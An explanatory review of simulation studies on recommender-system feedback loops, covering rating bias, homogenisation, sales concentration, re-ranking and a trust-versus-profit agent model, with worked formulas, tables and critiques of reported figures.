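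A simple way to write such a bias is

$$\text{reported rating} = \text{true rating} + b \times (\text{displayed prediction} - \text{true rating})$$

where $b$ is 0 for a consumer who ignores the prediction and 1 for one who repeats it. Suppose a film deserves 3 stars from a certain group of viewers, but the system predicts 4 and displays that number. With $b$ = 0.5, the first viewer reports 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 3.5.

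The system now retrains. Suppose this moves its prediction halfway towards the reported rating, from 4 to 3.75. An honest rating of 3 would have moved it to 3.5. The next viewer with the same taste sees 3.75 and reports 3.375, so the prediction falls only to about 3.56. The measured error is also too small. In the first round, the prediction was wrong by a full star but differed from the reported rating by only half a star.

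The error that remains after five such rounds depends heavily on $b$:

| Strength of the pull, $b$ | First reported rating | Prediction after one round | Error after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Each equal increase in $b$ adds more to the final error than the one before. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.07 stars, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds 0.49. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their far richer simulation, where accuracy, relevance and diversity all declined and large biases had disproportionately large effects.

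A value of 0.5 is probably too high for a typical viewer, since Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report an average shift of about 0.35 stars per star in laboratory experiments. With $b$ = 0.35, the error after five rounds in the example would be 0.14 stars. The researchers also report no discernible shift when people saw a recommendation list without predicted ratings, so this feedback loop might be weak or absent on the many services that don't display them.

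The damage in the simulation was greatest for items that were less popular and whose content was less distinctive. Less popular items have fewer ratings, so each error changes their average more. If one viewer overstates a rating by half a star, the average of two ratings rises by a quarter of a star, but the average of 100 ratings rises by only 0.005 stars. It is less clear why less distinctive items were also affected more, but a film that resembles many others may pick up the errors in their ratings too.

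Somebody could also distort the predictions on purpose, for example to promote a few products. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) simulated this in an earlier working paper with the same title. Even when the distortion affected few items for a short time, it substantially amplified the harm from biased ratings and had long-lasting effects on what people consumed.

One would not predict this from the five-round example. Suppose the system correctly predicts 3 stars, but someone raises the displayed number to 4 for one round. With $b$ = 0.5, the viewer reports 3.5 and the prediction moves to 3.25. After five more rounds without interference, the error is 0.06 stars. But the example assumes that people keep watching and rating the film whatever its predicted rating. In a full simulation, predictions also affect which items people choose, and a collaborative filter uses each rating to predict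 other people's opinions of other items. A brief distortion can therefore change which ratings the system collects later.

Removing the bias from old ratings is hard because a service cannot tell from a rating alone whether a prediction influenced it. A viewer who reports 3.5 may have thought the film deserved 3.5, or she may have thought it deserved 3 and been influenced by a prediction of 4. If the service had recorded the displayed prediction and knew that $b$ was 0.5, it could solve the equation above and recover the true rating of 3. Zhou and colleagues found that historical ratings alone are unlikely to be enough, and they propose two corrections that use additional information a platform could collect.

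### More similar behaviour without better choices

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) examines whether people benefit when a recommender repeatedly trains on choices it has influenced. The simulated consumers submit no ratings, and the system learns only from their choices.

Each community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive in every round. A user's tastes and an item's attributes are each a list of 20 numbers. Combining the two lists as in matrix factorisation gives the average utility of that item for that user, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation draws the actual utility from a narrow distribution around this average. On average, the user knows 98% of this utility in advance, while the platform knows none of it.

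In each round, every user picks the item with the highest value of

$$\text{rank}^{-0.8} \times \text{known utility}$$

where rank is the item's position on the user's list. An item in first place keeps its full known utility, but one in tenth place has its utility multiplied by 0.16. If the first item is worth 0.3 to a user and the tenth is worth 0.9, their scores are 0.30 and 0.14. The user takes the first item, though she would have enjoyed the tenth three times as much. Users cannot repeat an item or decline to choose.

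Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the items. Four were versions of ordinary recommenders: overall popularity, matching on item attributes, matrix factorisation, and a social method based on what a user's connections had chosen. The other two were a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true utilities. All of them mixed new items into the lists.

They tested two training schedules. In the first, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, then the recommender trained once and made recommendations for another 50. In the second, the recommender started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90. The paper also gives a length of 1,000 rounds, which doesn't fit either schedule. The researchers averaged their results over ten randomly generated communities.

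To measure how similar people's behaviour became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and have four in common, the index is 4/16 = 0.25, and if they have six in common, it is 6/14 = 0.43. Because people with similar tastes should often like the same things, some overlap is desirable, so they subtracted the overlap that the same users would have had with ideal recommendations.

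After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap between users above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing with more rounds, without a corresponding gain in utility. Pairing users at random gave a similar result. Popularity-based recommendations made the whole population most alike, and matching on attributes had the smallest effect of the four ordinary methods.

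The contrast between the two schedules suggests that repeated retraining is responsible, but the schedules also differ in other ways. A recommender trained once can recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and no user can choose the same item twice. Its best suggestions gradually run out, which may partly explain why its effect fades.

For all the recommenders, users whose utility was further below the ideal generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may lose out, because a recommender that describes everyone with a few factors represents them poorly. That is plausible, but they show a trend across individual users and don't directly compare people with common and rare tastes. The trend also can't establish that becoming more similar caused the loss, because a poor model of someone's tastes could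 produce both.

Consumers in this simulation know their own preferences unusually well. A recommender can help them by moving a good item up the list, but they learn almost nothing from it about whether they will like the item. Someone choosing among unfamiliar novels may know much less than 98% of what each is worth, and could gain more from a good recommendation. The simulation is good evidence that retraining a recommender on choices it has influenced can make behaviour more alike without making people better off, but it gives no reason to expect the same balance of effects on a particular bookshop's website.

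In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the recorded choices to correct for the recommender's influence. With repeated training, this could both increase utility and reduce the excess similarity. They recommend that platforms at least record which recommendations were in place when consumers made each choice.

### Uncertain and changing preferences

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) simulated consumers who choose items based on beliefs about what they will like. Each consumer chose increasingly similar items over time, even without a recommender. Recommendations made each person's consumption more varied, but they also made different people's consumption more alike.

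This is compatible with the results of Chaney and colleagues, whose Jaccard index measures overlap between people rather than the variety in one person's choices. Suppose Ana watches only war films and Ben watches only farces. If a recommender persuades both to watch the same two war films and the same two farces, each watches a wider variety of films than before, but their overlap rises from 0 to 1. The studies also differ in that Aridor and colleagues compare recommendations with no recommendations, under which people narrow their own choices, while Chaney and colleagues compare them with ideal recommendations.

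Chaney and colleagues also hold tastes fixed. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto in which tastes develop with exposure. In the model, people need some exposure to an unfamiliar style before they enjoy it, but they tire of it after too much. One simulated recommender treats high engagement as a sign of high quality. It stops showing an unfamiliar genre when engagement is low, and keeps repeating old favourites until people are bored. Another accounts for the effect of familiarity on enjoyment but optimises only for the short term, and it also explores too little.

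In Knight's simulations, moderate errors in predicting people's immediate choices improved their long-term satisfaction, because the errors occasionally put an unfamiliar item on the list and gave people a rest from their favourites. Knight had no data from real listeners or viewers. The model concerns tastes that evolve over ten or twenty years, whereas platforms usually test their recommendations over a few weeks or months.

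## Simulations of diversity and popularity over time

If viewers converge on the same few films, the suppliers of other films lose their audience. In the 2000s, some writers expected recommenders to lead people away from hits and towards niche products, while others expected them to make the hits bigger. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, tried to reconcile the two views, starting with a model simple enough to solve on paper.

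### A model with two items

Consumers arrive one at a time, and each buys either item A or item B. A consumer who ignores recommendations picks A with probability $p$. The shop recommends whichever item has sold more so far, or tosses a coin if sales are equal, and the consumer follows the recommendation with probability $r$. Each item starts with one sale.

If A is ahead, a consumer can buy it by following the recommendation or by ignoring the recommendation and picking A anyway. If B is ahead, only the second route leads to A. The probability that the next consumer buys A is therefore

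$$P(\text{A}) = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if A is ahead} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if B is ahead} \end{cases}$$

If two items, A and B, are equally attractive ($p$ = 0.5) and consumers follow 30% of recommendations, the leader gets 65% of new sales. A's overall share then tends to 0.65 if A stays ahead and to 0.35 if B does. Without recommendations, each item would end up with half of sales.

Chance in the early sales determines which item wins. Suppose the first consumer buys A. Each later sale extends A's lead with probability 0.65 and shortens it with probability 0.35. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that B ever catches up is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. If A's lead reaches five sales, this probability falls to 0.54 to the fifth power, or about 0.05. At a lead of ten, it is about 0.002.

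Some values of $p$ and $r$ allow only one outcome. If $p$ = 0.9 and $r$ = 0.25, A gets 67.5% of new sales even when B is ahead, so B can't keep its lead and A's share always tends to 92.5%. Two outcomes are possible only if $p(1-r)$ is below one half and $p(1-r)+r$ is above it. The table gives the first example and four from the paper, with the probability that each product wins calculated from Fleder and Hosanagar's formula.

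| $p$ | $r$ | A's possible long-run shares | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 or 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.14 or 0.89 | 52% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 or 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 or 0.85 | 73% |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 100% |

When consumers follow three quarters of recommendations, a mild preference for A hardly affects which product wins, but the winner gets nearly all the sales. A recommender can also make sales more even. With $p$ = 0.6 and $r$ = 0.25, B sometimes wins with 55% of sales, which is closer to equality than the 60:40 split without recommendations. But this happens only about 19% of the time, and the average over both outcomes is still more concentrated than without recommendations, as it is for most combinations of $p$ and $r$.

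### Fifty consumers and fifty products

The shop in the two-item model gives everyone the same recommendation. A personalised recommender might avoid the problem, since different groups could each have their own favourites. Fleder and Hosanagar tested this by simulating 50 consumers and 50 products, placed at random on a two-dimensional map of tastes. Consumers prefer products close to them, and may buy nothing. At first they mostly know the mainstream products in the middle of the map and a few near their own position. A recommendation makes a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it.

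An ordinary collaborative filter, which recommended the best-selling product among similar customers, raised the average Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81 over 1,000 runs. A second version took each product's sales among similar customers and divided them by its total sales, to avoid repeatedly recommending products everybody already knew. It also raised the average Gini coefficient, to 0.74, and the coefficient rose in 83% of runs. Both versions rely on past sales, so a product that few people have bought is unlikely to be recommended, even to someone it would suit.

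Consumers nevertheless discovered new products. Under the ordinary filter, the average number of products a person knew rose from 5.98 to 6.33, but the average number of different products a person bought fell from 1.67 to 1.47. Under the second version, people knew an average of 6.79 products and bought 1.83 different ones. Only the second version made each person's purchases more varied while making total sales more concentrated. Researchers now call this combination the diversity paradox, and some field experiments have found it too.

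The size and even the direction of the effect depend on what the recommender replaces. When the shop displayed its five best-selling products, the Gini coefficient was 0.85. A shop that replaced such a list with either collaborative filter would therefore make its sales less concentrated. The effect also depends on how persuasive the recommendations are. When they only informed people that a product existed, the second version made sales slightly more even.

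### Similar accuracy, different effects on the catalogue

Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015), in *What recommenders recommend*, asked whether accuracy scores indicate these effects. They used about 400,000 ratings of 963 films by 4,896 MovieLens users. Six of their recommenders had RMSEs within 0.02 stars of one another but differed greatly in how many different films they placed in at least one user's top ten.

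The simulation then ran for 50 rounds. In each round, every user picked a film at random from a personal top ten and gave it a rating drawn from the overall distribution in the data. The recommender then retrained on the enlarged dataset. The last column of the table shows how the Gini coefficient of the number of ratings per film changed.

| Recommender | RMSE | Films in any top ten at the start | Concentration over 50 rounds |
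|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine, self-tuning | 0.846 | 597 | Fell |
| Slope One (average rating differences between films) | 0.855 | 122 | Rose slightly |
| Neighbouring users | 0.856 | 268 | Fell |
| Koren's factorised neighbourhood model | 0.861 | 37 | Rose slightly |
| RF-Rec (most frequent ratings) | 0.862 | 42 | Rose strongly |
| Neighbouring films | 0.863 | 68 | Rose slightly |

Of the 12 recommenders plotted on the MovieLens data, three, including RF-Rec, strongly increased the concentration of ratings. A recommender based on neighbouring users spread ratings more evenly across the catalogue, although its RMSE differed from RF-Rec's by only 0.006 stars.

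The recommenders were similarly accurate only at predicting ratings. BPR has no RMSE because it learns to rank items rather than predict stars. When the researchers ranked the whole catalogue, 12.9% of the films in BPR's top tens were ones that users had given five stars in the hidden data, compared with 7.1% for the method with the best RMSE. An offline test can therefore distinguish these recommenders if it uses a different accuracy measure. But a good score on that measure does not show that a recommender's effect on the catalogue is harmless, since BPR was among the three that concentrated ratings most.

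The number of films on the lists doesn't predict the long-run effect very well either. BPR initially recommended 865 of the 963 films to somebody, far more than any method in the table. But the films it recommended had an average of 854 ratings, about twice the catalogue average, so its followers added ratings mainly to films that already had many. Koren's method recommended only 37 films, with an average of 357 ratings, which may be why it increased concentration only slightly.

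The results also varied with the data. One matrix factorisation method made ratings slightly more concentrated in the MovieLens data but less concentrated in a Yahoo! Movies dataset. Jannach and colleagues warn that their simulation exaggerates the effects, because its users choose only films on their recommendation lists.

### Adoption rates on Amazon and Last.fm

In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues dropped that assumption by varying the adoption rate. They started from real records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Unlike ratings, these records show repeated consumption. The Last.fm items are 9,254 artists, while the 1,448 Amazon items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products.

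The simulation runs as follows:

1. Train and test a recommender on six months of real records.
2. On each simulated day, let every user consume as many items as the real person did on that day.
3. For each item, follow the recommender with a probability equal to the adoption rate. A user who does so draws from a list of 20, with higher-scored items more likely.
4. Otherwise, let the user choose independently from a set of candidates. Of these, 40% are items currently popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own most frequent choices, and 20% are random items the user has never tried.
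5. Retrain at the end of each month, and continue for 24 months.

The simulations covered eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs of each combination. Six were collaborative filters, ranging from a simple neighbour method to neural networks, and two also used descriptions of the users and items.

On Amazon, sales generally became more concentrated as adoption increased. The largest change came from SpectralCF, a collaborative filter that analyses the network of links between users and items. At the end of the two years, the Gini coefficient of total consumption rose from 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 to 0.95 at a rate of 1. Coffee, already the most popular of the items examined, sold 36% more at a rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

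BPR and DCN-V2, one of the methods that used descriptions, also increased concentration sharply. Under these two and SpectralCF, the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. On Last.fm, overlap rose by 15% at most and concentration changed little. Listeners mostly returned to artists they already knew, and the neighbour method directed some of them to obscure ones.

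In the Amazon dataset, checking item coverage in the initial test on real data was enough to identify the recommenders that concentrated sales most, though the simulation was needed to estimate how large the effect became. SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 each recommended fewer than 8% of the items to anyone, while each of the other five recommended at least 39%. Accuracy would not have identified these three, because they all had higher NDCG scores than two of the recommenders that concentrated sales less.

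### Why individual diversity seems to rise and fall

Barlacchi and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient for each person to measure how unevenly their consumption was spread over the items they had consumed. A lower value means more individual diversity. At the end of the two years, the value was generally lower at high adoption rates, slightly so on Amazon and markedly on Last.fm, but it rose over time within every run.

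Invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini near the start | Individual Gini after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The last column shows more varied consumption among people who follow recommendations, but variety declines across both rows. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, compared adoption rates on Amazon data and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. In 2026, largely the same team called that increase "illusory" and concluded that the loop progressively narrows what individuals consume.

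The second conclusion goes further than the results allow. The researchers report that individual diversity fell at every adoption rate they tested, including 0. At that rate nobody follows recommendations, so the recommender cannot be narrowing people's choices.

The run with no adoption serves as a control. In the invented table, the Gini coefficient rises by 0.10 with or without recommendations, so recommendations contribute nothing to the rise. They leave people with more varied consumption than they would have without them. Barlacchi and colleagues describe similar trajectories at all adoption rates, whereas the coefficient would rise faster at high rates if recommendations sped up the narrowing. Comparing end states is therefore the better way to estimate the effect of recommendations, since the runs differ only in how often people follow them.

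The rule for independent choices may explain why diversity falls without recommendations. Four fifths of the candidates are items that are already popular or that the person consumes often. The rule also makes popularity matter more to people whose past consumption is more uneven. Without the rule's smaller terms and with its randomness parameter set to 1, a person with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 is about twice as likely to choose an item with ten times the sales of another as to choose that other item ($10^{0.3}$ ≈ 2). A person with a coefficient of 0.6 is about four times as likely ($10^{0.6}$ ≈ 4). Uneven consumption can thus make later consumption still more uneven, and a different rule might produce a different trend.

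The measure itself may be another reason, because it ignores items a person has never consumed. If Ana has played ten artists ten times each, her Gini coefficient is 0. If she then plays five new artists once each, it rises to 450/(15 × 105) = 0.29, which counts as a loss of diversity even though she has explored more music. A person who has only played one artist also scores 0, the most diverse score possible. Barlacchi and colleagues noticed a related problem on Last.fm, where SpectralCF reduced the individual Gini coefficient mainly by redistributing people's listening among artists they already played.

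These objections don't apply to the increase in concentration on Amazon, because that result comes from comparing adoption rates and measures consumption across the whole catalogue.

### Accuracy and coverage over fifty rounds

A provider that wants to prevent concentration could choose a recommender that covers more of the catalogue, or keep its recommender and adjust the lists before showing them. Holzleitner and colleagues simulated both approaches on two MovieLens datasets, a set of Amazon music ratings, and ratings from the review site Epinions. They used eight personalised recommenders and a list of the most popular items. In each of 50 rounds, every user received a list of 30 items, picked one at random and rated it, usually at about 4 stars, and then the recommenders retrained.

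The most accurate methods tended to cover less of the catalogue. iALS, a form of matrix factorisation, and the linear model EASE^R had the highest NDCG scores but recommended some of the fewest different items. The relationship was fairly loose, since a neighbour method and a neural network called Mult-VAE combined some of the widest coverage with medium to high accuracy. Nearly all the recommenders made consumption more concentrated over time, though one neural method consistently made it more even on the smaller MovieLens dataset.

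The accuracy results from later rounds are hard to interpret because the simulated users have no tastes. They are as likely to pick the thirtieth item on their list as the first, and they would rate either at about 4 stars. After adding these picks to the data, the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the interactions to training and 20% to testing. A growing share of the test set therefore consists of items that users picked only because the same recommender had listed them.

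By the last round, each user has made 50 simulated picks. Their share of the data depends on how many real interactions the dataset had to begin with:

| Dataset | Real interactions per user | Simulated share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 96 | 34% |
| MovieLens-100k | 59 | 46% |
| Epinions | 35 | 59% |
| Amazon Music | 10 | 84% |

If a recommender showed everyone the same 30 songs, the simulated picks would be easy to predict because they would all come from those 30. The recommender could score well even if the songs suited nobody, much like the one in Yeung's model that predicted hidden purchases best where it matched users' tastes worst. A rising NDCG in this simulation is therefore not evidence that recommendations are improving. Scores from before the first simulated pick don't have this problem, and Holzleitner and colleagues found that the simpler models' strong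 performance was stable over time. The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and coverage therefore doesn't come only from simulated picks.

Random picking affects the concentration results differently, because real people tend to choose items near the top of a list. Spreading choices evenly over 30 places could therefore understate how much attention the top items get. But the simulation also assumes that everyone always follows the recommendations, which probably overstates concentration, so the net error could go either way.

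### Whether re-ranking has a lasting effect

Re-ranking changes the order of a recommender's list to serve some goal besides accuracy. Holzleitner and colleagues tested two established methods. The first, xQuAD, divides the catalogue into a "short head", the smallest group of popular items that together account for 80% of interactions, and a "long tail" of everything else. It favours variety across the two groups. The second is calibration, applied here to the mix of popular and obscure items instead of genres.

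Both methods have a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much accuracy they give up. In a simplified version, each item's new score is

$$(1-w) \times \text{predicted relevance} + w \times \text{bonus}$$

Suppose a hit film has a predicted relevance of 0.9 and no bonus, while an obscure film has a relevance of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.25. At $w$ = 0.4, the hit still leads by 0.54 to 0.46, but at $w$ = 0.6 the obscure film leads by 0.39 to 0.36. A small weight may therefore leave the order of a list unchanged. In the simulation too, popularity bias fell noticeably only with weights of 0.6 or 0.8.

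On MovieLens-1M, where users had rated about 3.4% of all possible films, BPR and EASE^R recommended less popular items on average with re-ranking than without it throughout all 50 rounds. xQuAD was often better than calibration at getting long-tail items onto lists. Combined with Mult-VAE, it also did the most to equalise how well the system retrieved popular and unpopular items that users had chosen.

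Re-ranking was much less reliable on Epinions, where the data covered only about 0.4% of user-item pairs. BPR's bias towards popular items grew especially quickly there, and even high re-ranking weights sometimes made little difference. Re-ranking might therefore help a music service least when it is new and has few ratings per listener, which is when unknown artists most need to be heard.

The simulation re-ranks the lists in every round, so the effect is also "lasting" only in the sense that it doesn't wear off while the provider keeps re-ranking. The results don't show whether a musician who gained listeners this way would keep them if the provider stopped.

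## A simulation of consumer trust, profit and reputation together

*Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, by Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, presents an agent-based model of a film service. The model includes the provider's profit, which the simulations of concentration and diversity leave out. The service chooses a recommendation strategy and keeps it for 1,000 steps, while consumers gain or lose trust in the service and post about their experiences on social media.

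The model tests the suggestion by Adomavicius and colleagues that promoting high-margin items can raise sales at first but reduce consumer trust later. Jannach and Adomavicius couldn't check this because their test covered only a single round.

### Five ways to rank the films

The consumers and films come from a small public dataset from MovieLens, which the research group GroupLens runs. GroupLens' *ml latest small README* (2018) lists 100,836 ratings of 9,742 films by 610 users, or about 165 ratings per user. Each user becomes one consumer agent.

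The dataset contains no profits, so Ghanem and colleagues drew each film's profit at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and kept it between 0 and 5. Profit means what the provider earns, after costs, when somebody watches the film. Consumers don't know the profits and don't consider prices.

At every step, the provider shows each consumer ten films that the consumer hasn't watched yet. It uses matrix factorisation to predict ratings, and four of its five strategies rank the films by

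$$\text{score} = \omega \times \text{predicted rating} + (1-\omega) \times \text{profit}$$

where $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Strategy | $\omega$ | Films at the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-first | 1 | Highest predicted ratings |
| Consumer-biased | 0.9 | High predicted ratings, with some weight on profit |
| Balanced | 0.5 | Highest sum of predicted rating and profit |
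| Profit-first | 0 | Most profitable, whatever the consumer's tastes |
| Popularity-based | – | Most often rated, whatever the consumer's tastes |

Suppose the provider predicts that Ana will give one film 4.6 stars and another 4.4, and it earns a profit of 2.0 from the first and 4.5 from the second. With $\omega$ = 1, the films score 4.6 and 4.4, so the first ranks higher. With $\omega$ = 0.9, the first scores 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.34 and the second scores 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 4.41, so the second ranks higher. The switch lowers Ana's predicted rating by 0.2 stars and more than doubles the provider's profit.

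The name "balanced" is a little misleading, because profits can vary much more than predicted ratings. If most of Ana's predicted ratings lie between 3 and 4, then at $\omega$ = 0.5 the gap between a 3-star and a 4-star film is worth half a point, while the gap between the least and most profitable films is worth 2.5 points. At $\omega$ = 0.9, the same gaps are worth 0.9 and 0.5 points, which is much closer to even.

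### How a film changes a consumer's trust

Consumers judge a film against the others the service could have offered. A film satisfies Ana if she enjoys it more than a threshold, $\underline{u}$. The threshold is set so that a share $\psi$ of her unwatched films have predicted ratings below it. In the main simulations $\psi$ is 0.75, so she expects a film from the top quarter.

Her actual enjoyment of a film, $u$, is its predicted rating plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.3 stars. The model keeps two running totals for her, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. After each film it adds the squared gap $(u-\underline{u})^2$ to $\alpha$ if the film met her threshold and to $\beta$ if it didn't. Her trust is the share of the total that is good:

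$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Squaring gives large surprises much more influence than small ones. If Ana's threshold is 3.8 and her enjoyment of a film is 4.3, $\alpha$ rises by 0.25. If her enjoyment of the next one is 2.8, $\beta$ rises by 1, so falling short of the threshold by a full star counts four times as much as exceeding it by half a star.

How much one experience changes trust also depends on how much history a consumer starts with. Ghanem and colleagues set the starting values from data on past experiences. If each of 165 past ratings counted as one experience, and 110 were good, Ana would start with $\alpha$ = 110, $\beta$ = 55 and a trust of 0.667. The disappointing film would reduce this only to 110/166 = 0.663. With $\alpha$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 1, her trust would also start at 0.667, but the same film would reduce it to 0.5.

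A long history makes trust slow to fall and even slower to recover. If Ana starts with $\alpha = 110$ and $\beta = 55$, her trust is 0.667. It would take 220 films that each missed her threshold by half a star to raise $\beta$ to 110 and lower her trust to 0.5. It would then take 440 films that each beat her threshold by half a star to raise $\alpha$ to 220 and return her trust to 0.667.

### From trust and reputation to a purchase

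Consumers sometimes post a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about the provider. Its reputation is the share of posts that are positive:

$$R = \frac{\text{positive posts}}{\text{positive posts} + \text{negative posts}}$$

The probability that a consumer watches one of the recommended films, called the consumption probability, is mainly her trust, with an adjustment for what other people post. A parameter $\Delta$ caps the adjustment, and social media has its full weight only once there are 5,000 posts. One formula that behaves this way is

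$$\text{consumption probability} = \text{trust} + \Delta \times V \times (2R-1)$$

where $V$ is the number of posts divided by 5,000, up to a maximum of 1. The last factor runs from −1, if every post is negative, to 1, if every post is positive.

If Ana's trust is 0.667, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and 3,000 of 4,000 posts are positive, then $R$ = 0.75 and $V$ = 0.8. The adjustment is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, which gives a consumption probability of about 0.71. With $\Delta$ = 0, the probability would equal her trust.

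If Ana decides to watch something, she picks one of the ten films on her list according to the model's probabilities. She then has a 10% chance of rating it for the provider. The provider recalculates its predictions every 100 steps.

Ghanem and colleagues combined the five strategies with four values of $\Delta$ (0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5) and three levels of expectation, making 60 settings, and ran each three times. Each run contains 610,000 decisions about whether to watch a film, so chance has little effect on the averages even with only three runs. More runs would not correct errors in the assumptions, because every run uses the same ones. Other researchers can change many of these assumptions, because the code is public (*rec strategies abm*) and keeps the model's parameters in a single settings file.

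### Results without social media

With $\Delta$ = 0 and $\psi$ = 0.75, the strategies produced these results over 1,000 steps:

| Strategy | Consumption probability | Profit per step | Total profit compared with consumer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-first | Rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 | Rose | – |
| Consumer-biased | Rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 | Rose | About 20% higher |
| Balanced | Fell to a much lower level | High at first, then fell | About 20% higher |
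| Profit-first | Fell almost at once, to the lowest level | High at first, then fell faster | Reported as about 26% lower |
| Popularity-based | Rose to about 0.62, then fell after about 150 steps | Lowest throughout | Lower |

Profit-first led early because it sold the most profitable films while trust was still high. The top ten of 9,742 random profits are all close to 5, twice the average, so the provider could earn about twice as much per film as under consumer-first. But trust fell, and the provider used up its most profitable films. After a consumer has watched the top 400, the next ones earn about 4.2 each. From then on, profit-first needs a consumption probability above about 0.48 to earn more per step than a consumer-first provider with a probability of 0.8.

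The two mixed strategies raised profit by 20% in different ways. Consumers watched about as often under the consumer-biased strategy as under the consumer-first one, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from a higher profit per film, about 3.0 instead of 2.5. The balanced strategy sold fewer films, but at a higher profit each.

After 1,000 steps, the balanced and consumer-biased strategies had about the same total profit. The balanced strategy had built up its total early and was earning less and less, while the consumer-biased strategy was still improving. Jannach and Leitner expect the consumer-biased strategy to overtake the balanced one in a longer simulation. Ghanem and colleagues recommend monitoring consumption as well as cumulative profit, because a provider that watches only the total could miss the decline.

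The simulated long run may correspond to many years of real time. A consumer who accepts a recommendation on 80% of the 1,000 steps watches 800 films, which takes more than 15 years at one film a week and more than two years at one a day. If real trust changed as slowly per film as it does in the simulation, a provider could benefit from a profit-heavy strategy for years before the long-run harm seen in the simulation appeared.

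### The effects of reputation and higher expectations

Social media made consumption change faster. With larger values of $\Delta$, the consumption probability rose more quickly under the consumer-first and consumer-biased strategies and dropped almost immediately under the others. After 1,000 steps, however, it was only slightly lower under those other strategies than without social media.

The early drop matters because the balanced and profit-first strategies make most of their extra money while consumers still trust the service. When consumers took account of social media, the consumer-biased strategy had the highest total profit at the end, instead of tying with the balanced strategy.

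Ghanem and colleagues found no dataset with both people's preferences and their social media activity, so they based the posting behaviour on existing theories and what they call intuitive assumptions. The direction of the effect is plausible, since people read reviews before buying. Its size depends on $\Delta$, whose value they chose rather than measured.

Higher consumer expectations also hurt the profit-heavy strategies. Raising $\psi$ from 0.75 to 0.85 or 0.95 means that a film has to be in the top 15% or 5% of a consumer's unwatched films to satisfy them. Trust was lower and fell faster than at 0.75, although it was still highest under the consumer-first and consumer-biased strategies. At 0.95, the balanced strategy lost trust especially quickly and ended with less total profit than the consumer-biased one.

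The two-film example shows why this might happen. The more profitable film has an expected enjoyment of 4.4, and the less profitable film has one of 4.6. If Ana's threshold is 4.3, the more profitable film will usually satisfy her. If her threshold is 4.5, that film will usually disappoint her, but the less profitable one will usually satisfy her.

### Did profit-first really end 26% behind?

The reported 26% doesn't fit the results with social media. In those simulations, profit-first and popularity-based compare with consumer-first as follows:

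| Reliance on social media, $\Delta$ | Profit-first | Popularity-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −8% | −28% |
| 0.5 | −17% | −31% |

More reliance on social media widens both gaps, as one would expect when a provider has unhappy customers. But if the profit-first strategy were 26% behind with no social media, a small amount of social media would have narrowed the gap to 8%, which contradicts that pattern. The 26% figure would fit at the top of the popularity column, so the text probably attaches it to the wrong strategy.

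Other evidence supports this. Jannach and Leitner, two of the model's three creators, later described the same curves and wrote that the consumer-first and profit-first strategies ended with "comparable" profits, and that the popularity-based strategy had the lowest. The original abstract also reports that the best mixed strategy was about 20% ahead of both pure strategies. If profit-first had been 26% behind consumer-first, the mixed strategy would have been about 62% ahead of profit-first (1.20/0.74 − 1), not 20%.

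The consumption probabilities are also roughly consistent with popularity-based earning 26% less in total than consumer-first. Profit per film is random and both ignore it, so each should earn about 2.5 per film. Their total profits should therefore differ by about the same percentage as the number of films they sell. By the end, the consumption probability was at least 0.8 for consumer-first and below 0.62 for popularity-based, which is more than 22% lower.

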